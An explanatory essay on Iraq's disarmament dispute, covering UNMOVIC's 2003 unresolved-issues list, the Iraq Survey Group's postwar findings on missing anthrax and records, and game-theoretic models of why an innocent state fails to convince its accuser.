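In *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, its working document of 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC grouped about 100 open issues into 29 clusters: five on missiles, six on munitions, seven on chemical weapons and 11 on biological weapons. For each cluster, it gave the history and its assessment, then listed actions Iraq could take to resolve the issues. An earlier resolution had required such tasks to be "clearly defined and precise", which UNMOVIC understood as protecting Iraq from demands that grew whenever Iraq met them.

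UNMOVIC set some of the missing weapons aside as harmless. It judged that any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active and that any leftover sarin was unlikely to be usable. This kind of argument can show that missing weapons pose less danger, but not what happened to them. Iraq made the same argument about missile fuel, but UNMOVIC found that the fuel would still work.

Many of the listed actions began with a request to present any remaining weapons or materials, which Iraq could not do if it had none. The alternative was usually to supply "credible evidence", and Iraq's ability to do that varied greatly between requests.

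| UNMOVIC's request | Could a disarmed Iraq have met it? |
|---|---|
| Employment records since 1998 for people from the old programs | Yes, for those who still had jobs in Iraq |
| Names of foreign suppliers | Mostly, but this would have exposed companies that broke the sanctions |
| Name and location of the officer who compiled the air force document | Probably |
| Private interviews with scientists | Only in part, because the state could stop pressing them but could not make them feel safe |
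| Fermenter records for 1989 and 1991 | Only if they had survived; Iraq said it had destroyed its biological records |
| Records showing the destruction of smallpox samples obtained in 1972 | Only if someone had kept them |
| An explanation for an undeclared type of botulinum toxin on a fermenter probe | Perhaps not, since UNMOVIC thought local contamination was possible |
| Evidence that Iraq made no more than two batches of VX after mid-1988 | Hardly, because this asks for proof of another absence |

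Some gaps in Iraq's weapons accounting could no longer be filled. Iraq had imported metal rings that fitted both missile bodies and warheads, and UNMOVIC hoped to count the warheads by counting the rings. Between 1998 and 2002, Iraq used about half of several thousand such rings in the Al Samoud 2 program. UNMOVIC concluded that an accurate count was no longer possible, and Iraq could not have restored that evidence in 2003 even by being completely honest.

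Iraq had little time to use the list, because UNMOVIC made it available to Council members on 7 March, less than two weeks before the war. Iraq already knew most of the questions from UNSCOM's 1999 report, but that report had not specified what would count as an answer to each one.

### Late attempts at proof

From late January Iraq became more active. It set up one commission to search for banned items and another for documents, with powers to enter private homes. In February it began digging again at Al Azzizziyah, a firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs. UNSCOM had stopped digging there in 1997 because of the danger from unexploded munitions. By 3 March Iraq had recovered eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. Some fragments had the black stripe or the internal coating that Iraq had used for biological bombs.

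These finds supported Iraq's account of where it had destroyed the bombs, but they could not complete the material balance. Biological and chemical bombs of this model had identical base plates, so a plate did not show what the bomb had contained. UNMOVIC also did not know how many bombs Iraq had made, since Iraq had changed its total from 1,200 to 1,550. Blix (2003) told the Council in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that the excavation would, at best, show how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site. Iraq would still have to establish how many it had produced.

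Iraq also proposed to measure how much anthrax it had poured onto the ground in 1991. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could measure this so many years later, and Blix warned that even a successful measurement would be "open to interpretation". If tests had shown that Iraq dumped exactly the amount it claimed, they still could not have ruled out another 10,000 litres that Iraq had never declared or brought to the site.

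Iraq made a similar proposal for VX. UNMOVIC replied that the important question was now whether the VX Iraq made in 1990 had been pure and stable enough to store, rather than whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes there. Iraq might have kept some of the VX if it was storable, and no measurement of quantity could show whether it was.

The most promising new evidence was a list of 83 people who Iraq said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Lists for biological weapons and missiles followed. Separate interviews with so many witnesses could have tested whether their accounts agreed on dates, places and amounts. But by 7 March only ten of the 38 people UNMOVIC had invited to private interviews, on any subject, had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix also argued that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, it must surely have records of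 what they destroyed. That does not necessarily follow, because officials could have compiled the names by asking around in 2003, but could not have reconstructed reliable quantities that way.

### Why the nuclear question was closer to an answer

The IAEA's position was different. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported in *IAEA Says It Has No Evidence of Prohibited Iraqi Nuclear Activities* (2002) that it had no evidence of banned nuclear work. The agency had reached a similar view in 1999, and its open questions were mostly about whether Iraq had restarted the program since then.

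The main reason for the difference was physical. By 1998 the IAEA had removed the nuclear material usable in weapons from Iraq and made sure the large plants for making more were destroyed. Iraq could not easily have replaced either without importing equipment and building something large. Biological weapons required much less. UNMOVIC noted that vessels in Iraq's food and drug factories could serve as fermenters with minor changes, and two ordinary sites together held over two tonnes of yeast extract. Iraq's honesty does not explain the difference, because in 1991 it had denied having either a nuclear or a biological weapons program.

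Even so, the nuclear file remained open. ElBaradei told reporters that Iraq still needed to supply "evidence to exonerate themselves", according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*. His example was a reported attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which the US government believed were for uranium centrifuges. Iraq's declaration described a short-range rocket made from such tubes. In this case, inspectors could compare the tubes with the rocket and with centrifuge designs without needing lost records from 1991.

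### Who had to prove what

On 9 January, in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) answered Iraq's plea to be presumed innocent. He said a court may acquit a person accused of holding illegal weapons if there is too little evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence if it wants others to believe it no longer has them. Inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq "cannot prove the negative". They would have to report that the absence of the item was "not assured".

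Blix was equally firm that missing evidence did not prove guilt. Speaking to the Council on 14 February about the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, he said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". This was consistent with Iraq having the burden of proof. If Iraq failed to meet it, the inspectors would report that they were uncertain whether the stocks existed, and the Council would have to decide how much uncertainty it could accept.

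The United States and Britain criticised the omissions in Iraq's declaration even before Blix had briefed the Council on it (RFE/RL 2002). In early 2003 they proposed a new resolution, whose draft text CBS News published. It would have had the Council note that the declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully. This wording closely followed Resolution 1441's definition of a further material breach.

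The two governments had some grounds for this. Iraq had left out the growth medium table, identified too few suppliers and named too few people. But these faults did not show that it had weapons. A declaration omits a stock of anthrax only if the stock exists, and UNMOVIC presumed that it did but had not found any. To make up for the missing evidence, both governments relied on intelligence that the inspectors could not examine.

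### Monitoring in place of an answer

UNMOVIC suggested that where no satisfactory answer could be found, the reinforced monitoring system might "provide compensation and confidence". Even if nobody could establish what had happened to every weapon made in the 1980s, inspectors could watch for any attempt to make more. In December, Blix had called this monitoring "a form of containment".

The system would have combined surprise inspections with surveillance aircraft, cameras and sensors at factories, import controls and random checks of road traffic. It was to continue after Iraq had disarmed, for as long as the Council wanted. Iraq would have built up a record that did not depend on papers from 1991, but its industry and armed forces would have lost privacy for a long time.

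Monitoring would have worked better against some weapons than others. To make sarin, Iraq needed import-controlled chemicals and corrosion-resistant equipment that it had little of, so inspectors could watch a limited number of items. UNMOVIC found no comparable items to watch for anthrax. Monitoring also could not rule out an old stock, since a buried container of spores needs no factory or imports, but it could have made it harder for Iraq to move such a stock or load it into weapons unnoticed. Whether that was enough depended on how much an accuser feared that Iraq might still have an old stock.

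On 7 March Blix estimated that the main remaining tasks would take months, even with active Iraqi help. The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March. The next day the war began, and Blix presented UNMOVIC's work program to the Council, which took no decision on it, as Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*. In June Blix reported that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its programs. But neither the inspections nor Iraq's explanations had shortened the list of items unaccounted for, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*.

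## 2003 to 2020: what Iraqi records and interviews showed after the war

After the invasion, US investigators could enter any building without the government's consent, take government archives and question senior officials in custody, which no inspector in Iraq had been able to do. They first looked for the missing weapons, and later tried to learn why Iraq had kept, destroyed or hidden them.

### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

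At a Pentagon conference in September 2002, former UNSCOM inspectors advised that the best way to find Iraq's weapons was to investigate with Iraqi help. War planners instead created a unit that followed the invading troops from one suspect site to the next, and it found no stocks. In May 2003 the US Defense Department and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group, with a staff of about 1,600 that included British and Australian members. Its first civilian head, David Kay, concluded that there was no stockpile and left Iraq that December. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over in January 2004.

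Duelfer writes in *Finding the Truth* that the group began with a pre-war list of more than 500 sites, many of which looters had reached first. Tips about new hiding places almost never produced anything useful, and many came from people who wanted a reward. The group then relied more on documents and witnesses. Coalition forces had seized thousands of boxes of paper, so staff scanned the pages, wrote short summaries and ordered full translations only when an analyst asked. Some of the documents that looked most important were forgeries of unknown origin.

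The group interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. After US forces captured Saddam in December 2003, a single FBI agent interviewed him for several hours a day over several months. Many witnesses were prisoners, and others began avoiding the group after US officials said publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial. Investigators therefore compared Saddam's account with those of his ministers. They also studied the oil ministry's records, which had survived the war in good order.

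Even with control of the country, the searchers could have missed weapons. Suppose their search had a 95% chance of finding weapons if Iraq had them. Someone who was 90% sure before the war that Iraq had weapons should still have put the chance at about 31%, based on the empty sites alone. The documents and interviews lowered that chance further because they helped explain where the weapons had gone.

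### Stocks, programs and intentions

The Iraq Survey Group (2004) completed its main report in September 2004 and added to it the following March. Its central finding was that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". According to the National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, Duelfer found no evidence of "concerted efforts" to restart the programs.

The Iraq Survey Group did find things that Iraq should have declared. An agricultural research centre held undeclared laboratory equipment, including a five-litre fermenter, though nothing indicated that anyone had used it or meant to use it for weapons. The Iraqi intelligence service had run covert laboratories that studied poisons for assassination. The group had no definitive evidence that the service made chemical weapons agents there, but thought it might have been planning to. Between 2004 and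 2011, US forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 was therefore incomplete, although the active programs and large stocks that Iraq's accusers expected did not exist.

The group had weaker evidence for its conclusion that Saddam wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended. Several officials told it that he did, and Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, thought Iraq could have had such weapons within two years of the end of sanctions. Saddam's former science adviser also expected him to rebuild the capability, but had never heard him say so explicitly. The minister for military industry wrote that Saddam had told officials Iraq did not intend to return to its old programs, provided the Security Council kept its promises, which included working towards a Middle East free of such weapons.

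No document recorded a plan to resume. Duelfer argued that analysts should not expect to find one, because Saddam often did not record sensitive decisions and his officials survived by anticipating his wishes. If he was right, the lack of a written plan does not count against the finding, but the finding still rests mainly on what prisoners remembered or inferred.

### The anthrax near the palace

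The group also heard an account of what happened to some of the missing anthrax. UNMOVIC had presumed in 2003 that about 10,000 litres might still exist. According to Fox News (2015), Rihab Taha, who had run the Al Hakam factory, told interrogators that in April 1991 her staff moved anthrax from there to a bungalow close to Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, about 20 miles outside Baghdad, and that later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it nearby. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist who took part in the interrogations, dated the dumping to July 1991, when orders came to destroy all biological agents at once.

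The dumping ground was within sight of the palace and surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime. According to *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report, the main reason those involved gave for their silence was that they were afraid to tell the government what they had left there.

If this account is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq had moved anthrax away from Al Hakam and right to doubt that staff had brought it all back for destruction, and was wrong only to presume that the anthrax had therefore survived. A former member of the program also told the group that Iraq had used about 550 kg of the peptone it declared "lost" to make undeclared anthrax, which supports UNSCOM's earlier suspicion that Iraq had invented the losses.

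The news reports drew on the same interrogations as the annex, so they do not confirm it independently, and the witnesses included people who had lied about the subject for years. Other witnesses described anthrax dumped in the desert north of Baghdad and three tons destroyed at Al Azzizziyah, but nobody could combine these accounts into a total. The Iraq Survey Group thought there was only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003, but it could not prove that Iraq had destroyed it all.

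The group also could not establish how many senior officials knew. It suspected that the official who answered to Hussein Kamal for the biological program knew, but he denied it. If Saddam did not know, he could have sincerely ordered a full declaration and still received a false one.

### Records that Iraq hid, burned or never made

Iraq had told the Council in a 1997 letter that it did not foresee having to prove the destruction of 1991, but witnesses said it had deliberately avoided written records. Saddam's secretary wrote that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Aziz said Saddam preferred this because documents could be exposed. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq destroyed the weapons secretly to conceal what it had possessed. Amir al-Saadi, a presidential adviser, compared the damage this secret destruction did to Iraq with the damage done by invading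 Kuwait.

Iraq did keep many technical papers. After the first declaration in April 1991, Kamal had the weapons programs' most important documents gathered, and the security services hid them. When he defected in August 1995, officers drove the papers to a farm west of Baghdad and burned them for nearly two days, destroying about a quarter. Then someone thought of blaming Kamal, and a convoy took the rest overnight to his chicken farm. UN inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, which suggested that someone had thrown dirt over them to make it look as if they had been there for a long time.

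UNSCOM had been right to suspect that Iraq was keeping records, but after the fire Iraq could no longer produce all of them.

The leadership then tried to collect what remained. In 1996 it made weapons scientists sign agreements to hand over any documents in their homes or face possible execution. A similar order in 1997 brought in rooms full of paper from the military industry ministry. The minister passed it to the Iraqi directorate that dealt with inspectors and did not know what happened to it after that. The threats may also have led scientists to destroy evidence, since anyone who found an old file after signing had good reason to burn it.

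### The CIA review and the intercepted order

In January 2006 the CIA completed *Misreading Intentions*, a secret review of how its analysts had interpreted Iraq's behaviour. It declassified parts of the review in 2012. *Misreading Intentions* judged that Kamal's defection had pushed Iraq into a policy of disclosure and better cooperation, and that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate. In extracts published by the National Security Archive, the review admits that analysts had not spent enough time considering this possibility.

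Other extracts, in Time, describe "clumsy but genuine" Iraqi moves towards transparency. To analysts, these moves seemed to confirm that Iraq could and would conceal evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?* quotes the reviewers as saying that Iraq's attempts to "close the books" renewed the hunt for weapons. The added distrust then strengthened Iraqi leaders' belief that the inspections were political and would never end the sanctions.

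"Mostly accurate" still allowed for serious falsehoods, including the anthrax account. The review also differs in emphasis from the 2004 report, in which the Iraq Survey Group called Iraq's compliance a "token effort". Both judgments can be partly right, because Iraq could have made real disclosures about its old programs while hoping to build new ones later. But that hope was not what the United States had accused Iraq of hiding in 2003.

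One example of the misreading is an intercepted order that Colin Powell cited to the Security Council, in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove mentions of "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Powell presented it as proof that Iraq was obstructing the inspectors.

The Iraqi Perspectives Project, a Pentagon study published in 2006, reconstructed the background from captured documents and interviews. Dupuis's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* explains that in late 2002 Saddam had ordered his officers to cooperate fully, to deny President Bush an excuse for war. The study concluded that the Iraqi military was removing the remaining traces of weapons it had once fielded, and that US intelligence had mistaken this for an attempt to hide current ones.

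A complying army might have given this order as readily as a guilty one, so the wording alone proved nothing. But Iraq made the order easier to misread, because outsiders could not tell deleting old references from deleting evidence. Its officers could instead have shown the inspectors the old references and explained them.

### Why Iraq acted as if it had something to hide

One explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran and other enemies to think he might still have the weapons, a strategy called deterrence by doubt. In June 2004 he told the FBI agent that fear of Iran was a main reason he misled the inspectors. The Pentagon study found that in the decade after the 1991 war he often pursued "purposeful ambiguity" to deter Iran, Israel and plotters at home. According to Dupuis, Saddam hid the state of Iraq's arsenal from many close advisers, partly because he feared Israel might attack if it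 learned he had no such weapons. In 2003 some senior officials still believed Iraq might have a hidden capability, though none claimed direct knowledge of one.

There are reasons to doubt that this was the main motive. Duelfer noted that Saddam talked to shape his legacy, and having bluffed Iran would make him look better than having blundered. The oil records also indicated that his highest priority was to escape sanctions, and doubt about his weapons helped prolong them. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview with Arms Control Today, Blix said he thought deliberate ambiguity was possible but found it peculiar that Iraq would maintain it until foreign troops occupied the country.

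Another explanation is that Iraq obstructed the inspectors in the late 1990s to protect Saddam himself. The organisations that guarded him, including the Special Republican Guard, had also hidden weapons documents and equipment. After the chicken farm episode, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's highest leaders were directing the concealment, so it began inspecting places connected with them. Inspectors looking for weapons records now had to examine the organisations that protected him.

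The Iraq Survey Group learned that the Iraqi intelligence service regarded all foreigners as spies on either Saddam's security or the military. This suspicion had some basis, since US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. Fear for Saddam's safety would explain why Iraq blocked access to places that held no weapons. Blix recalled disputes over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty, though he suspected national pride was also involved. But that fear does not explain the false figures on anthrax production.

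Braut-Hegghammer (2020) emphasises in *Cheater's Dilemma* that, because of Iraq's earlier lies, both further admissions and continued denial made an end to sanctions unlikely. The disclosures of 1995 and 1996, for example, led to the destruction of Al Hakam and other equipment, more aggressive inspections and less trust in Iraq's later declarations. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. It tried instead to weaken the sanctions, partly by allocating oil to people and countries that might help it in the Security Council.

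Braut-Hegghammer adds that "principal-agent problems" made the dilemma worse. These arise when leaders cannot be sure that subordinates are carrying out orders or telling the truth. The scientists who hid the Radwaniyah dumping from their own government are an example. Saddam could threaten to execute people for keeping documents, but the fear of execution also discouraged them from admitting what they had already done.

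These explanations fit some episodes better than others.

| Episode | Deterrence by doubt | Protecting Saddam | Cheater's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret destruction, 1991 | Weak, since it removed the real deterrent | Weak | Strong, since a full admission would have exposed earlier lies |
| Disputes over access to palaces and security sites, 1996–1998 | Possible | Strong | Partial |
| Silence about the anthrax at Radwaniyah | Weak, since staff feared their own government | Partial, because of the site's location | Strong |
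| Orders to cooperate, late 2002 | Weak, unless Saddam had given up the bluff | Partial, since invasion had become the greater danger | Partial, since past lies made the cooperation hard to believe |

The main disagreement is over whether Saddam wanted other states to doubt that Iraq had disarmed. If he was bluffing to deter Iran, inspections that publicly cleared him would have removed a deterrent he valued, and he might have accepted them only with some other protection. If he feared for his safety, inspectors might have gained more by keeping intelligence agencies out of their work. A firm promise to lift sanctions would have mattered most if the main cause was Iraq's dilemma over how much to disclose about its past weapons programs.

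Even so, all three motives could have operated together. Saddam could have let Iran wonder about his weapons while his guards obstructed inspectors for their own reasons and frightened scientists hid what they had done. The bluff is least convincing for the final months before the war, because by then he had ordered his officers to cooperate. The dilemma better explains why real cooperation in those months did so little to change his accusers' minds.

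### Were the analysts unreasonable?

It was sensible to suspect Iraq, which had denied its biological program for four years, forged papers and planted false remains for inspectors to find. In 2005 the WMD Commission, the US presidential commission on the intelligence failure, found no sign that intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence. They had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". Blix said in 2003 that he would not have been surprised if US forces had found weapons, and that the anthrax evidence had brought him close to asserting that some remained.

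The analysts also had little fresh information. Duelfer pointed out that the United States had lacked relations with Iraq for more than a decade, and that its agencies had come to depend on UN inspectors' data instead of building sources that would outlast the inspections. When UNSCOM left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information about Iraq.

But this evidence justified only suspicion, and Vice President Cheney went further in August 2002 when he said there was "no doubt" Iraq had such weapons. Other evidence suggested that it did not. Blix told Arms Control Today that UNSCOM had destroyed the vast majority of the weapons before the end of 1994 and had found little to destroy afterwards. Kamal's papers showed that Iraq had lied in the past, but they did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon.

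Suppose an analyst in 1996 thought there was a 10% chance that Iraq had really changed, and then saw a sign of openness that was twice as likely if Iraq had changed than if it hadn't. The analyst's estimate should have risen to about 18%, and three such independent signs should have raised it to about 47%. An analyst who never considered that Iraq might have changed could not make this adjustment. Even after the war, Duelfer found analysts in Baghdad still testing the old assessments instead of asking what had actually existed.

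*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic chapter on Iraq's nuclear disarmament, places more of the blame on policy. It argues that successive US governments had treated Iraq as the leading "rogue state" since the early 1990s, which kept them from considering that inspections might have succeeded. This criticism is strongest on the nuclear program, because the IAEA had removed the weapons-usable material by 1998 and reported no sign of a surviving program. The chapter also faults the commission for not examining how politicians used intelligence. British minutes from July 2002, which the National Security Archive reproduces in part, record the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reporting from Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". That charge concerns what governments wanted to hear from analysts and how they used it, so the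 commission's finding that analysts believed what they wrote does not answer it.

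## 2008 to 2023: models of why an innocent state is not believed

Most explanations of why nobody believed Iraq depend on particular people, such as a secretive president or analysts who never considered that Iraq might have changed. Political scientists and economists have also asked whether an innocent state could fail to convince its accuser even if both governments reasoned well. They use small models called games, which specify the players, what each can do and what each knows. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs.

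### The point at which an accuser attacks

An attack can seem worthwhile to an accuser that has no proof of guilt. Suppose an undetected program would do the accuser 100 units of harm, while an attack would do it 20 and always end the program. If the accuser thinks there is a 30% chance of a program, it expects 30 units of harm on average from waiting, so it attacks. It holds back only if it puts the chance below 20%.

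Suppose the accuser starts with a 50% belief that the state has a covert program, and inspectors find nothing. If the inspections had an 80% chance of detecting a program, Bayes' theorem lowers the belief to about 17%, and the accuser does not attack. If they had a 70% chance, the belief falls only to about 23%, and the accuser attacks, although the state has behaved the same way and the odds are more than three to one that it is innocent.

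The dividing line in this example is a detection probability of 0.75. In general, a clean search prevents an attack only if

d > 1 − [t/(1−t)] × [(1−p)/p]

where p is the accuser's belief before the search and t is the cost of an attack divided by the cost of an undetected program. The table shows the detection probability a search needs.

| Belief before the search | Attack costs 20 | Attack costs 1 |
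|---|---|---|
| 10% | No search needed | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

An accuser that thinks an attack is cheap compared with the danger therefore demands a search that no inspectorate could carry out.

### Attacks on states that are not arming

This trade-off between the danger of waiting and the losses from attacking is central to a model by Debs and Monteiro. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) summarises the model for general readers, and *Known Unknowns* (2014) presents it in full. In the model, a weak state decides whether to start a weapons program, which produces weapons only after a delay. A stronger state has imperfect evidence of that decision and must choose whether to attack before any weapons are ready.

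If the stronger state could see every program, it could credibly threaten to attack any it saw, so the weaker state would not start one and there would be no war. But if the stronger state might miss a program, the weaker state may be tempted to start one, and the stronger state may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro call an attack on a state that was not arming "mistaken".

William Spaniel, a political scientist who criticised their account of Iraq, described a simple version in which the accuser sees nothing of what the weaker state does. The accuser's costs are still 100 and 20. A finished program is worth 50 to the weaker state and costs 10 to build, and an attack destroys it. If the weaker state always built, the accuser would always attack, and the weaker state would lose the 10 it had spent. But if the weaker state never built, the accuser would never attack, so the weaker state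 would gain 40 by building after all.

In the only equilibrium, both states randomize. The weaker state builds 20% of the time, which makes waiting and attacking equally bad for the accuser. The accuser attacks 80% of the time, so a state that builds has a 20% chance of keeping something worth 50, an expected gain that equals the building cost of 10. In 64% of cases, the accuser attacks a state that is not building anything. The figure is so high because this accuser has no evidence.

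Governments do not choose at random whether to build weapons, and the result does not require them to. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains that in its own model the weaker state may follow a firm rule, such as building only if the program is cheap. If the accuser does not know what the program would cost, it faces the same odds as if the choice were random.

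In the full model, war becomes more likely as the strong state's information gets worse, and as its losses from attacking get smaller relative to the shift in power the attack would prevent. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which actually had a nuclear weapons program. North Korea could have done great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. If the accuser in the example above would lose 80 instead of 20 by attacking, it must be more than 80% sure before it attacks.

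They explain the timing by the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made US officials more afraid of weapons reaching terrorists and less confident of detecting a threat in time. They cite the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Cheney, under which the government should treat a very unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. A clean search can do little under such a rule, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

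Their account of Iraq has a weakness, though. They argue that the main US motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, but inspectors had come closer to an answer on nuclear weapons than on Iraq's other suspected weapons.

### When an unarmed state prefers doubt

An innocent state may also have reasons not to prove its innocence. Baliga and Sjöström study a small power that starts without advanced weapons and faces a big power that has them. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and learns the result in private. It then admits or refuses inspectors, and the big power decides whether to attack. Inspectors in this model never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so if the small power refuses them, it must have a reason other than error or expense.

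The small power may be "normal" or "crazy", and a crazy one might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can establish whether the small power has weapons, but not whether it is normal or crazy. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always attacks, or an opportunist, which attacks a small power it knows is unarmed but not a normal one that is armed.

In one equilibrium, every small power refuses inspection. An unarmed state refuses because an opportunistic big power would attack if it knew the state was unarmed. An armed state refuses because a big power that saw its weapons would suspect it of being crazy and might attack. Since both refuse, the big power learns nothing from a refusal. In simpler models of disclosure, anyone with good news reveals it, so observers can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

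The same game has another equilibrium, in which armed states admit inspectors and unarmed states refuse, so a refusal shows that the state has no weapons. An accuser therefore cannot know what a refusal means without knowing what the state fears.

Doubt can also reduce the incentive to arm. When all small powers refuse inspection, a normal one gains from trying to arm only if the chance of an attack is above

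κ = k/(σγ)

where k is the cost of the program, σ is the chance that it succeeds, and γ is the harm that the weapons would spare the state in an attack. With k = 2, σ = 0.5 and γ = 20, κ is 20%. Suppose that half of all possible big powers are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks. A state that everyone knows to be unarmed then faces a 50% chance of attack, so it tries to arm. If nobody knows, some opportunists hold back, and the chance of attack can settle at 20%, where arming is only just worth the cost. Some normal states then do not bother.

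If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power is better off without inspections, because fewer states arm. The small power may gain, because doubt protects it when it is unarmed, or lose, because when it is armed, an opportunistic big power may attack by mistake when visible weapons would have deterred it. If weapons cost so much that a state would not arm even if inspections would reveal that it was unarmed, the usual case for inspections holds.

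Baliga and Sjöström give Saddam Hussein as an example of this "deterrence by doubt". The model could fit Iraq's position towards Iran, if Iran was an opportunist, but it does not fit the US threat in 2003 to attack Iraq for having weapons. They include only one big power and leave the case of several to later work, whereas Iraq had to consider Iran and the United States at once.

### When access itself is dangerous

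*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies another reason to refuse inspections, which applies even if the accuser would never attack a state just for being unarmed. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see things such as air defences, troop numbers or the routines of a leader's bodyguards. This information could help an accuser win a war or overthrow the government.

In their model, one state might arm and another, the monitoring state, wants to stop it. In each round the monitoring state either offers a peaceful settlement or takes costly action, which could mean invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. If it makes an offer, the other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept, and whether to arm in secret. The monitoring state may miss secret arming but never raises a false alarm. Opening up makes arming easier to detect, and may also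 improve the monitoring state's chances in a war.

A deal that relies on inspections must then meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough that cheating does not pay, and it must not expose so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. If τ is the chance of detecting secret arming in a given round, a deal needs

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the least monitoring that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If deterrence needs a 70% chance of detection, but any access that gives more than 50% would make an attack attractive, no deal is possible.

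If inspectors' access had no military side effects, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile, and both would avoid an arms race or a war. Coe and Vaynman therefore agree with Debs and Monteiro that hidden information is necessary for this kind of war. They argue that it stays hidden because the accuser cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn.

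The US–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles are useful evidence because the inspection plan changed while the two states and the missiles stayed the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and US officials later decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would identify banned missiles as they left without revealing the design of permitted ones. Some cheating could go undetected under this plan, but the two sides reached a treaty. The change of plan may not fully explain the treaty, because the Soviet Union also had a new leader from 1985.

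In Iraq the trade-off was severe, because the organisations that guarded Saddam had also hidden the weapons programs. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman write that senior US officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be refusing out of fear for the regime.

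Coe and Vaynman dispute Debs and Monteiro's view that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no covert weapons or programs. They argue that permanent inspectors at every possible site would have satisfied the United States, and that the Iraq Survey Group had this kind of access at modest cost after the invasion. Their argument is more convincing for active programs than for old stocks, since even the Iraq Survey Group could not establish that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax. The group also had this access only because the regime had fallen, which was what Saddam feared.

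Their model does not quite describe an innocent state. Without a deal, the state in the model stays closed and arms, whereas Iraq often resisted access even after it had stopped its programs. The model needs another step to explain why an innocent state would refuse access.

### When innocent and guilty states both refuse

Suppose the accuser again starts at 50%, with a detection probability of 0.8, and the accused state would lose 100 if attacked. The accused state sees a 30% chance that the accuser would lose only 20 by attacking. Otherwise, the accuser would lose more than 100 and would never attack. If the accuser remains suspicious, the accused state therefore loses 30 on average by refusing inspectors.

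Opening up also brings a loss, because inspectors might reveal information to coup plotters or bomber crews. An innocent state bears only this loss, since a clean search ends the danger of attack. A guilty state bears it too, and faces an 80% chance that inspectors find the program. Combined with the 30% chance that the accuser is willing to attack, this adds 24 to its expected loss.

| Cost of opening up | Innocent state | Guilty state | Accuser's belief after a refusal |
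|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Opens | Opens and hopes the inspectors miss the program | Nobody refuses |
| 6 to 30 | Opens | Refuses | 100% |
| Above 30 | Refuses | Refuses | 50%, as before |

An accuser that treats refusal as a confession is assuming the middle row. If granting access would threaten the government's survival, the bottom row is more accurate, and refusal should not change the accuser's belief. But an accuser that started out thinking guilt was 50% likely is still above its 20% threshold for attacking, so it may attack an innocent state that had a good reason to refuse.

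Real states fall between these rows because the harm from opening up varies. Suppose this harm is above 30 for 40% of innocent states and between 6 and 30 for the rest, and every guilty state refuses. Of 50 guilty and 50 innocent states, all the guilty ones and 20 innocent ones refuse, so a refusal raises the accuser's belief that a state is guilty from 50% to about 71%. To judge a refusal, the accuser needs to estimate how dangerous access would be for an innocent government. The accuser may estimate this poorly, especially if it is the source of the danger.

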